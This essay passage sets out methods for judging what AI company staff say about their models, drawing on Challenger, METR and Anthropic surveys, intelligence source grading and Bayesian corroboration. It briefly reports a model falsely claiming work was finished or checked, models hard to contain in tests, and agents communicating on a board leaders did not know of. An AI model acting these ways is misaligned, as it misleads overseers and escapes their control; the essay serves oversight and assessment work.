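Still, an assessor can't simply believe the engineers. Feynman also collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines alone. Engineers at Rocketdyne, who built the engines and knew them best, gave the lowest risk of failure, 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

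In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman described how he got some of these numbers. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down, on separate pieces of paper, the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. Two engineers put it at about 1 in 200 and the third at about 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000. If Feynman had asked them to answer aloud, with the manager going first, the engineers might have softened their answers.

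Feynman allowed that managers may have believed their own figure, but thought this would show an almost incredible lack of communication between them and their engineers.

### How engineers came to accept the damage

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a more worrying account, in which the working engineers shared the mistake. She traced NASA's decisions about the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints. The design did not allow for the rings to erode, but hot gas eroded them on some early flights. Engineers investigated each time and made repairs, such as adding heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely.

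Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, rather than with the original design. The standard therefore slipped over several years without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Times Higher Education quotes her as saying that the managers and engineers who worked most closely on the joints believed they were acceptable. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that nobody had broken the rules or knowingly gambled with lives.

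The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. But they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. If an assessor had visited a year earlier, the same engineers could have described the damage to the rings accurately and then said it was safe to fly.

An assessor should therefore ask for the measurements separately from the verdict, and find out how the limit has changed. At an AI company, that might mean asking, "How many unread alerts would have worried you a year ago?" Older documents are useful because staff who have adjusted gradually may not remember having a stricter standard. Recent leavers and new recruits may also notice things that other staff have stopped seeing.

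### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

METR's trial of AI coding tools, which ran from February to June 2025, is the best-known measurement of how well technical staff judge AI's effect on their own work. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists on open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

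The programmers never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. "AI saved me an hour" is therefore a claim about cause and effect, which they could not directly observe.

The slowdown found in the first trial may be out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time, AI appeared to cut the returning programmers' time by 18% (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new recruits' time by 4% (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect.

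METR thinks these figures are probably too low because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to work without AI. It decided the results were too unreliable to measure the current effect of AI and began redesigning the study. Its options include shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same tasks.

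So the first trial does not show that AI slows programmers down today. The gap between what programmers felt and what METR measured is still relevant to assessors, although it comes from only 16 people. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. Programmers who misjudge AI's effect now could just as easily be underestimating it.

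METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Both answers can be true. For example, someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour. Without AI, it would have taken a week, and they wouldn't have bothered to build it.

METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff were more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may also have overreacted to it.

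### Staff surveys as evidence about models

AI companies increasingly rely on their staff's opinions because their models now exceed what the tests can measure. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had beaten the top human thresholds on all its automated research tasks. Passing such tests doesn't prove that a model can do a researcher's job, so the company asked people who had been working with the model.

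| Model and date | People | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools? | Five chose more than the lowest option at first; after follow-up, none did, but one never answered directly |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | How much more productive does it make you? | From 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% |
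| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher now, or within three months? | One said it already could; four gave it a 50% chance within three months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 | How much more productive does it make you than having no AI? | Typically about four times |

The staff productivity estimates in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 vary widely enough to call for caution. AI suits some jobs better than others, but staff may also be answering different questions.

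METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people and report what access respondents had to the model and for how long. It doubted that staff who hadn't used a model much could judge the most it might achieve.

METR also objected to how Anthropic followed up. In February, Anthropic went back only to the five people whose answers implied more risk. METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even polite follow-ups bias the results if only people who gave high answers get them, because people who misread the question and answered too low don't get a chance to correct themselves.

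In April, Anthropic didn't follow up with respondents, although it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. This difference in method makes the two surveys' results look further apart than they are. Five of 16 people initially gave one of the higher answers in February, and five of 18 did in April. If the questions were similar enough to compare, most of the reported change from "none" to five came from dropping the follow-up. It would be better to question everyone again, or a random selection, and publish the answers from before and after.

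Anthropic concluded that the April survey was consistent with Mythos Preview being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this was the wrong question, since the same results might also be consistent with the model being able to. His objection seems a little harsh about the model's abilities at the time, because 17 of 18 people who had used it didn't think it could do this yet. But the survey gives little reassurance about the following three months. One "yes" in 18 also doesn't mean there is a 1 in 18 chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The person who said yes may have misunderstood the question, or may have found a kind of work where the model was unusually good. An assessor should ask to interview that person first.

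Anthropic recruited 132 engineers and researchers for a 2025 survey of how they used Claude by advertising the survey internally and approaching staff directly. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* starts with the respondent's name and includes a later question about how much of their work involved AI 12 months earlier. Collecting names is reasonable for a survey about working habits, particularly if researchers want to interview people later, but it would be a bad way to ask staff whether the company was underestimating a danger.

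### What "four times as productive" means

Anthropic didn't explain exactly what it had asked the staff who reported a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the number could mean several things. It could mean that, without AI, staff would need four times as long to do last week's tasks, or that the company would need four times as many people. The strongest reading is that AI helps as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. On that definition, Redwood's own rough guess was 1.55 times.

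The definition affects how dangerous the number looks. Redwood estimates the effect on AI research as *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is how much faster staff work and *C* is the growth in computing power for experiments. If staff work four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be:

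(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast

That is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a sign of danger. On these assumptions, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to reach it. Anthropic estimated that the gain reported in its survey would have to be roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood admits that its exponents are uncertain, but the two estimates are so far apart that they probably refer to different things. An assessor who knows only that staff said "four times" can't tell how close the company is to its own threshold.

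Redwood wants an outside organisation to survey staff who understand the definitions, even if they aren't a representative sample. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity. Managers can compare the output of many people, which a programmer can't. But for the chance that a particular system will fail, an assessor would do better to ask the engineers who work on it, as Feynman's experience at NASA suggests.

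### Checking what staff report

Specific claims are easier to check than general impressions. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledged a bias, since it checked only claims that the model had done something impressive. If staff had overlooked one of the model's contributions or credited it to a colleague, nobody would have corrected the mistake.

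In June 2026, Anthropic still relied mainly on its staff's daily experience to judge that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, couldn't replace its researchers. But it supported this judgement with a sample of 886 uses of the model. In 41 of them, the model stated a guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't.

This count is better evidence than another opinion poll, because an assessor could ask to see the sample and recount the mistakes. But Anthropic used Claude to find the mistakes, so the count may leave out some that Claude is bad at noticing. Anthropic also gave no comparable count for human engineers, who sometimes claim to have tested things they haven't.

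### What staff expect to happen

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published on 16 October 2026, compares two surveys from that August, one of the company's staff and one of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed much more about the future. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

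If staff were more confident mainly because they had seen secret models, they would probably have disagreed with the public about present abilities too, unless they left those models out of their answers. The difference seems to come more from how the two groups extrapolate. Staff have watched several generations of models improve and know more about what is coming next. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so many staff might have given the same answer before they joined.

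The 91% measures how much staff agree, not how accurate they are. Staff may well be right, and the public isn't a neutral standard for judging them because most people don't follow the field closely. An assessor would learn more by asking staff for forecasts that can be checked in three or six months, recording the answers, and seeing whose were accurate.

### Shares, secrecy and shared beliefs

Many staff own shares in their company, and even a small financial interest can distort an honest judgement. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave students the same file on a motorcycle accident and assigned each student to represent one side. They asked the students to predict what a judge had awarded and offered a bonus for accuracy. Students on the injured person's side predicted about $14,500 more than those on the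 other side.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect at an AI company, and it is hard to guess which way it would go. Shareholders benefit if people believe that a model is powerful or that it is safe, which could lead staff to overstate what models can do and understate how dangerous they are. But in a survey like the one on Opus 4.6, saying that the model was very capable could have led to stricter safety rules, so a shareholder might have been tempted to understate its abilities.

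There is better evidence that employees predict their company's performance poorly. Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, looked at how much of their retirement contributions American employees put into their employer's shares. Employees put in about 40% at companies whose shares had done best over the previous ten years, and about 10% at companies whose shares had done worst. Their choices did not predict how the shares did afterwards.

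Colleagues also influence one another. Google once ran internal markets in which staff bet on events, including the outcomes of its own projects. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that the bets were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's share price was rising. People who sat within a few feet of each other tended to bet the same way. An assessor who interviews ten engineers from one room may therefore get far fewer than ten independent opinions.

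Staff forecasts are still worth collecting. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that prediction markets among staff at Google, Ford and a third company beat the companies' own expert forecasts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower. An assessor could ask staff for private written forecasts of whether a safety fix will be ready by the release date, and compare them with the official schedule.

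Secrecy inside a company limits what each person can know. One of the OpenAI leaders who hadn't heard about the agents' message board could have honestly told an assessor in June 2026 that no such thing was happening, and been wrong. It helps to ask staff, "If this were happening in another team, how would you find out?", because someone who can't answer that can't rule it out.

The table suggests how an assessor might treat different kinds of statement before considering who made them.

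| What the insider says | How far to trust it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| "I closed those alerts without reading them." | Accept it for most purposes, especially if it makes the speaker look bad | Check the log if an important conclusion depends on it |
| "We normally read every alert." | Test it | Count how many alerts staff opened in a random sample of weeks |
| "That safeguard is running." | Test it, unless the speaker has checked recently | Ask who last tested it, when and how |
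| "That's within the normal range." | Accept the measurement, but test the verdict | Find the original limit and every change to it |
| "It happened because we were short of staff." | Treat it as a hypothesis | Look at similar cases when the team was fully staffed |
| "AI makes me four times as productive." | Test it | Ask what the number means, then compare it with timed tasks or finished work |
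| "The model can't do my job." | Give it some weight if the speaker has used the model a lot | Ask for recent examples of failure, and talk to colleagues who disagree |
| "Nobody here is worried about this." | Accept it only as the speaker's impression | Run an anonymous survey |
| "It won't be able to do that by spring." | Treat it as a forecast | Get separate written probabilities from several people, and check them in spring |

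## Grading and combining insider accounts

An assessor also has to weigh who made a statement, and decide what to conclude when five people say similar things and a sixth disagrees. Intelligence analysts have worked on these problems for decades, and official inquiries have described the analysts' mistakes in detail.

### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. Each report gets a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information.

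| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible, with confirmation from other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter grade reflects the source's record, and the number reflects how well the claim fits what is already known. Keeping them separate makes sense because a source's record doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true.

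The code works less well for AI company staff than for spies who report for years. An engineer who contacts an assessor for the first time has no record, so the engineer is graded F. If nobody else has mentioned the subject, the claim is graded 6. An assessor's most valuable tip may therefore start out as F6, which means "unknown". It would be a mistake to treat that grade as worse than E5.

A single letter grade also implies that a person is equally reliable on every subject. The engineer might deserve an A for saying which alerts they closed last Friday and a D for predicting when the next model will be ready, so it is better to grade people separately on each subject.

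### How people use the grades

Raters are meant to choose the letter and the number independently, but Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) found that raters mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3. Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978) found that raters may use their opinion of the source to judge whether the information is true. In *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), Irwin and Mandel suggested that B2 is popular because it makes a report sound useful without making the rater sound overconfident.

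It is reasonable to believe a claim more readily when a reliable person makes it. But if an assessor raises the number in a grade like "B2" for that reason, a later reader may count the source's good record twice, since the letter already reflects it. The assessor can avoid this by choosing the number as if a stranger had made the claim.

People also interpret the labels inconsistently. In *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (1975), Samet gave US army captains reports about two camps, one report per camp, with different grades such as A3 and C1, and asked which camp was more likely to be attacked. Samet also asked them how likely an event was if a report with each grade predicted it. A captain who chose the camp with the A3 report should have given A3 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, the two answers conflicted or the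 probabilities were equal, and nearly all the captains were inconsistent at least once.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. The two groups answered in much the same way, although 62% of the analysts already knew the scales. Both gave the letter and the number roughly equal weight when judging how likely they were to use a piece of information. When judging how trustworthy it was, they gave more weight to the letter, which grades the source. An earlier study had suggested that people judge conflicting grades, such as A5, less consistently than matching ones. Kelly and colleagues found that this result probably came from how the study scored the answers, so the question remains open.

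Participants in these last experiments saw only the grades, whereas an assessor can also read the statement. The code is still useful as a reminder to ask two separate questions, but an assessor should add a sentence explaining each grade.

### Curveball

"Curveball" was the American code name for an Iraqi chemical engineer who had defected to Germany. In early 2000, US defence intelligence began circulating his claim that he had worked on a project to build seven mobile biological weapons plants. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had such plants. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, shortly before the US invaded Iraq. Investigators found no such plants after the invasion, and in 2011 Curveball admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

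In its 2005 *List of Findings and Recommendations*, a presidential commission blamed the failure mainly on the agencies' heavy reliance on one man, Curveball. The estimate had cited multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, two of the others had supplied one each, and a third was a defector whom the agencies had already identified as a fabricator. A CIA division chief who heard serious doubts about Curveball initially thought they hardly mattered, because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence.

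The CIA's analysts had never questioned Curveball themselves. German intelligence controlled access to him and, according to the National Security Archive, refused to certify his information or hand over transcripts of his interviews. His reports reached the CIA through Pentagon officers who translated them back into English. A Senate report said this had led to misunderstandings (Los Angeles Times, *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*). His German handlers later described his information as often vague, mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm (Los Angeles Times, *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*).

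In December 2002, two CIA officials argued about whether to rely on Curveball. An analyst, who won the argument, said Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. An officer from the division that dealt with the German service replied that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She also thought he could have got some of his details from public sources.

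The officer was right to ask whether the same evidence would exist if the source were lying. A chemical engineer making up a weapons plant would also get the chemistry right. American contractors had reproduced the design the source described and found that it worked, but this showed only that such a plant was possible.

The agencies made other mistakes that an AI assessor could easily repeat:

- When satellite images didn't show the mobile plants, analysts concluded that Iraq was hiding them. They didn't consider that the plants might not exist.
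- The estimate called Curveball "credible". The agencies apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but most readers would have thought they had found him honest.
- Confidence spread from one subject to another. An analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on the confidence about biological ones (Los Angeles Times, *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*). The commission called this "layering", because each new judgement left out the doubts about the one beneath it.

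### Hearing staff through a company contact

An assessor who hears from staff only through a company contact is in a similar position to the CIA's analysts. Suppose the contact writes, "Several engineers confirmed that the team reads every alert." The assessor doesn't know how many engineers confirmed it, what the contact asked them, or whether they were describing their own work or repeating what their manager had told them. One may have said "we try to read every alert", which the contact then summarized as "the team reads every alert".

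The contact may have good reasons for standing between the source and the assessor. German intelligence had a source to protect, and a company may want to spare its engineers repeated questioning. But a company also has a stake in the answer, which makes its summaries riskier to rely on. Having the company attest to a summary makes the company more accountable but doesn't add another witness.

When a company contact passes on what engineers said, the assessor should count the message as one source unless they can learn more, and describe it as "a company contact, reporting what an unknown number of engineers said". The assessor could ask for the engineers' own written words and for a conversation with an engineer the contact didn't choose. If the company refuses both requests, the assessor should note this in the report.

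Doubts can also get lost inside the assessor's own organisation. An interviewer may notice that an engineer was guessing, but the colleague who writes the summary may leave this out. The interviewer should therefore check the final wording. CIA staff who had doubts tried to do this with Powell's speech, but had little success.

### The American rules on sources and confidence

The 2002 estimate also expressed confidence without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. The estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require better standards in 2004. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued them in 2007 as Directive 203 and has since revised them.

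ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives each expression of likelihood a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is separate from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. You can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, while you might say 50% about a coin you have never seen, but with little confidence. The directive doesn't allow analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

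Kelly and colleagues object that probability and confidence aren't fully independent. If analysts put something at 99%, they have left so little room for error that "low confidence" makes no sense. The objection is right about extreme probabilities, but the distinction is still helpful in the middle of the range, where most judgements based on insiders' accounts will fall.

The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. An assessor could define them by how far one more good piece of evidence might move the estimate. If a single interview could move it from 50% to 80%, confidence is low.

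Under a companion rule, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206), analysts should describe what affects a source's quality, such as access, motivation, possible bias, expertise and the age of the information. They should also cite the most original suitable source. The directive strongly encourages them to summarize the evidence as a whole, including which sources matter most and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. In 2002, such a summary would have shown that nearly all the evidence came from one man.

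An assessor can protect an engineer's identity by keeping the full description private and publishing a vaguer one, such as "two people with direct knowledge of the alerts".

### How much a second source adds

Arithmetic shows why it matters so much whether insider accounts are independent. Suppose an assessor's starting estimate, called the prior, is a 20% chance that a company's monitoring team routinely closes alerts without reading them. An insider then says that the team does this, and the assessor judges that the insider would be four times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false.

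It is easiest to work in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

The insider's likelihood ratio is 4, so odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, become 1 to 1, or 50%. If a second, independent insider of the same quality says the same thing, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second insider is only repeating the first, they would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so their ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 50%.

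The assessor usually won't know whether the second insider is repeating the first. Suppose an independent insider would make the claim 40% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, while someone repeating the first insider would make it whether or not it was true. The table shows the result.

| Chance that the second insider is repeating the first | Estimate after hearing both |
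|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a one-in-four chance that the second insider is only repeating the first more than halves the evidence their account adds. So an assessor may learn more by finding out how the second insider got the information than by looking for a third.

Counting reports instead of people can make an assessor far too confident. If an assessor treated 100 reports from one person as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, their probability that the claim is true would rise from 20% to more than 99.9%.

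Two insiders may be independent sources if they did different jobs, learned about the matter at different times, or can each add details the other doesn't know. If they use the same unusual phrase or make the same mistake, one may have got the story from the other, or both may have read the same internal report. The best check is often a different type of evidence, such as a log of closed alerts.

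Denials belong in the calculation too. Suppose the two independent insiders have brought the estimate to 80%, and then a third, equally well placed, says the team reads its alerts. If that answer is four times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the estimate falls back to 50%. An assessor who is looking for problems may be tempted to leave such an interview out.

The result is only as reliable as its inputs, which nobody has measured for AI company staff. If the first insider's ratio were 2 instead of 4, the estimate would rise from 20% to only 33%, and if it were 10, the estimate would rise to 71%. Trying several values is worthwhile because a conclusion that holds for only one of them isn't ready to publish.

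### When a company won't answer

A refusal to answer can also be evidence, but its strength depends on what the company usually does. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's team closes alerts unread, and asks the company whether it does.

| How the company behaves | Chance it refuses if the claim is true | Chance it refuses if the claim is false | Estimate after a refusal |
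|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses nearly every question | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Often refuses, for legal or commercial reasons | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Usually answers questions like this | 60% | 10% | 86% |

To find out which row applies, an assessor can record the company's answers and ask some harmless questions of the same kind. If the company also refuses to say how many alerts its team handled in a quiet month, its refusal to answer questions about unread alerts means little.

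If a refusal raises the estimate, a clear denial should lower it. Suppose the company in the last row always either refuses to answer or denies the problem. A denial would then lower the estimate to 31%. An assessor who becomes more suspicious whatever the company says makes the same mistake as the analysts who couldn't find Curveball's plants.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The arithmetic works best for a single yes-or-no claim. When there are several possible explanations, intelligence agencies often use analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer developed this method at the CIA and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against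 it. Heuer wanted analysts to try to disprove their ideas because people tend to pick a favourite explanation and look for support.

The method is good for identifying useless evidence. For example, the responders to the 27 June alert at OpenAI may have thought the activity was normal, trusted the outer controls, or doubted their authority to stop the run. Evidence that a responder had closed similar alerts before is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them. A message in which a responder asked who was allowed to stop the run would fit the third explanation much better than the first.

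Tests of analysis of competing hypotheses have been disappointing. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced bias towards a favoured explanation only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it didn't follow all the steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed.

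*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. The researchers cut the average error by 61% with two simple statistical steps. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly, then combined the answers of several analysts.

The method also doesn't stop an analyst from entering the same story several times, so a table with 100 rows from Curveball would have looked very persuasive. It still seems worth spending an hour on the table to check that nobody has forgotten an explanation. Two or three assessors should then write down their own probabilities before discussing them, and average the results.

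### Grading a real claim

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. An outside assessor would have to decide how far to believe this claim, which would be important if true.

Assessors first need to establish what the claim means. It is about what staff believe, which is separate from whether they are right. "Many" could mean 50 people or most of the company. "Can't be released safely" could mean never, or not until the company improves its safeguards. Mills reported that some insiders thought the problem was fixable and others wanted companies to stop training new models.

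Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, and attributed some of the story to people inside and outside the companies. The article doesn't break them down by company or job. If 20 were employees, and the companies had 10,000 staff between them, Mills would have heard from 0.2% of the workforce. Worried staff were probably overrepresented. But two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and makes it very unlikely that one person with a grudge invented it.

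**What did they see directly?** Employees know their own opinions but have only an impression of what "many" colleagues think, and they probably talk most to people who share their views. Mills reported tests in which models were difficult or impossible to contain. Some employees may have run those tests, while others may only have heard about them. One researcher Mills quoted was talking about what would happen if companies kept making models smarter, not about whether today's strongest model is too dangerous to release.

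The insiders' accounts are probably not fully independent, since colleagues influence one another. In August, an unnamed source had already told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). This source could easily be one of the same insiders. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) repeated the claim within hours, citing Axios, so the two articles should count as one source.

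The best additional support for the claim comes from people who gave their names. In September, Jacob Coxon publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives (Fortune, 2026). Another insider, Marks, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune). Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that month that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe (quoted in Mills). These statements show that serious concern isn't limited to anonymous sources or junior staff. But they came two months earlier and were about AI development in general, so they only partly support a claim about releasing particular models.

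Actions can be more convincing than opinions because they cost money. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, but Anthropic said the same month that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

An unreleased model isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger system it called Model 2, but told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory models it didn't intend to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

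Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the claim in the replies that Mills printed. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. The lack of a denial is weak support for the claim at most, since a press office can't easily deny what thousands of employees think, and both replies would have made sense if only a small group were worried.

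At least three explanations fit nearly all of this evidence. The belief could be widespread, it could be common mainly on the safety teams, or many staff could think the models aren't safe to release *yet*. The remark about senior employees counts slightly against the second. Nothing in the article clearly distinguishes the first from the third.

Under the Admiralty code, an assessor might give Axios a B for its record, but the unnamed people must get an F. The claim that *some* staff at both companies hold this view deserves a 2, and the claim that *many* do deserves a 3. The directive's terms allow a more precise answer, although the probabilities below are judgements that another careful assessor might make differently.

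| Version of the claim | Likelihood | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models much stronger than their public ones | Almost certain | Both have shown results from such models, including Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Some staff at both companies think their strongest model can't be released safely at present | Almost certain | More than two dozen sources, and similar concerns from named insiders |
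| At least one in ten technical staff at each company think so | Likely | Concern seems to reach senior staff, but nobody has published a count |
| Most staff at both companies think so | Unlikely | Nothing in the article shows that the view is this common |

Confidence is high in the first two judgements but low in the last two, because one good survey could completely change either of those. None of the four establishes that the models are too dangerous to release. Staff opinion is a good reason to investigate whether they are, but an assessor would also need test results and details of the safeguards.

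A source summary in the style of Directive 206 might read:

The judgements about how many staff hold this view rely mainly on one news article. Its reporter heard from more than two dozen unnamed people, some outside the companies. We have not spoken to these sources, and we don't know how many had worked with the models or how much they had influenced one another. Named insiders expressed related concerns in September. No one has surveyed a representative sample of staff.

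The next step should be an anonymous survey of technical staff at both companies, using a method that protects people who give an unwelcome answer. It should ask each person to consider the strongest model they have worked with and say whether their company could safely release it next month with its current safeguards. It could then ask those who say no whether six more months of safety work would be enough. The assessor should report the results separately for safety teams and everyone else, if the groups are large enough to hide individuals.

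Documents would help too. If many staff do object, some have probably said so in release reviews or in comments on test results. METR's team at Anthropic is well placed to ask for these. Apollo could ask OpenAI for them only if the company first widened the scope of Apollo's assessment.
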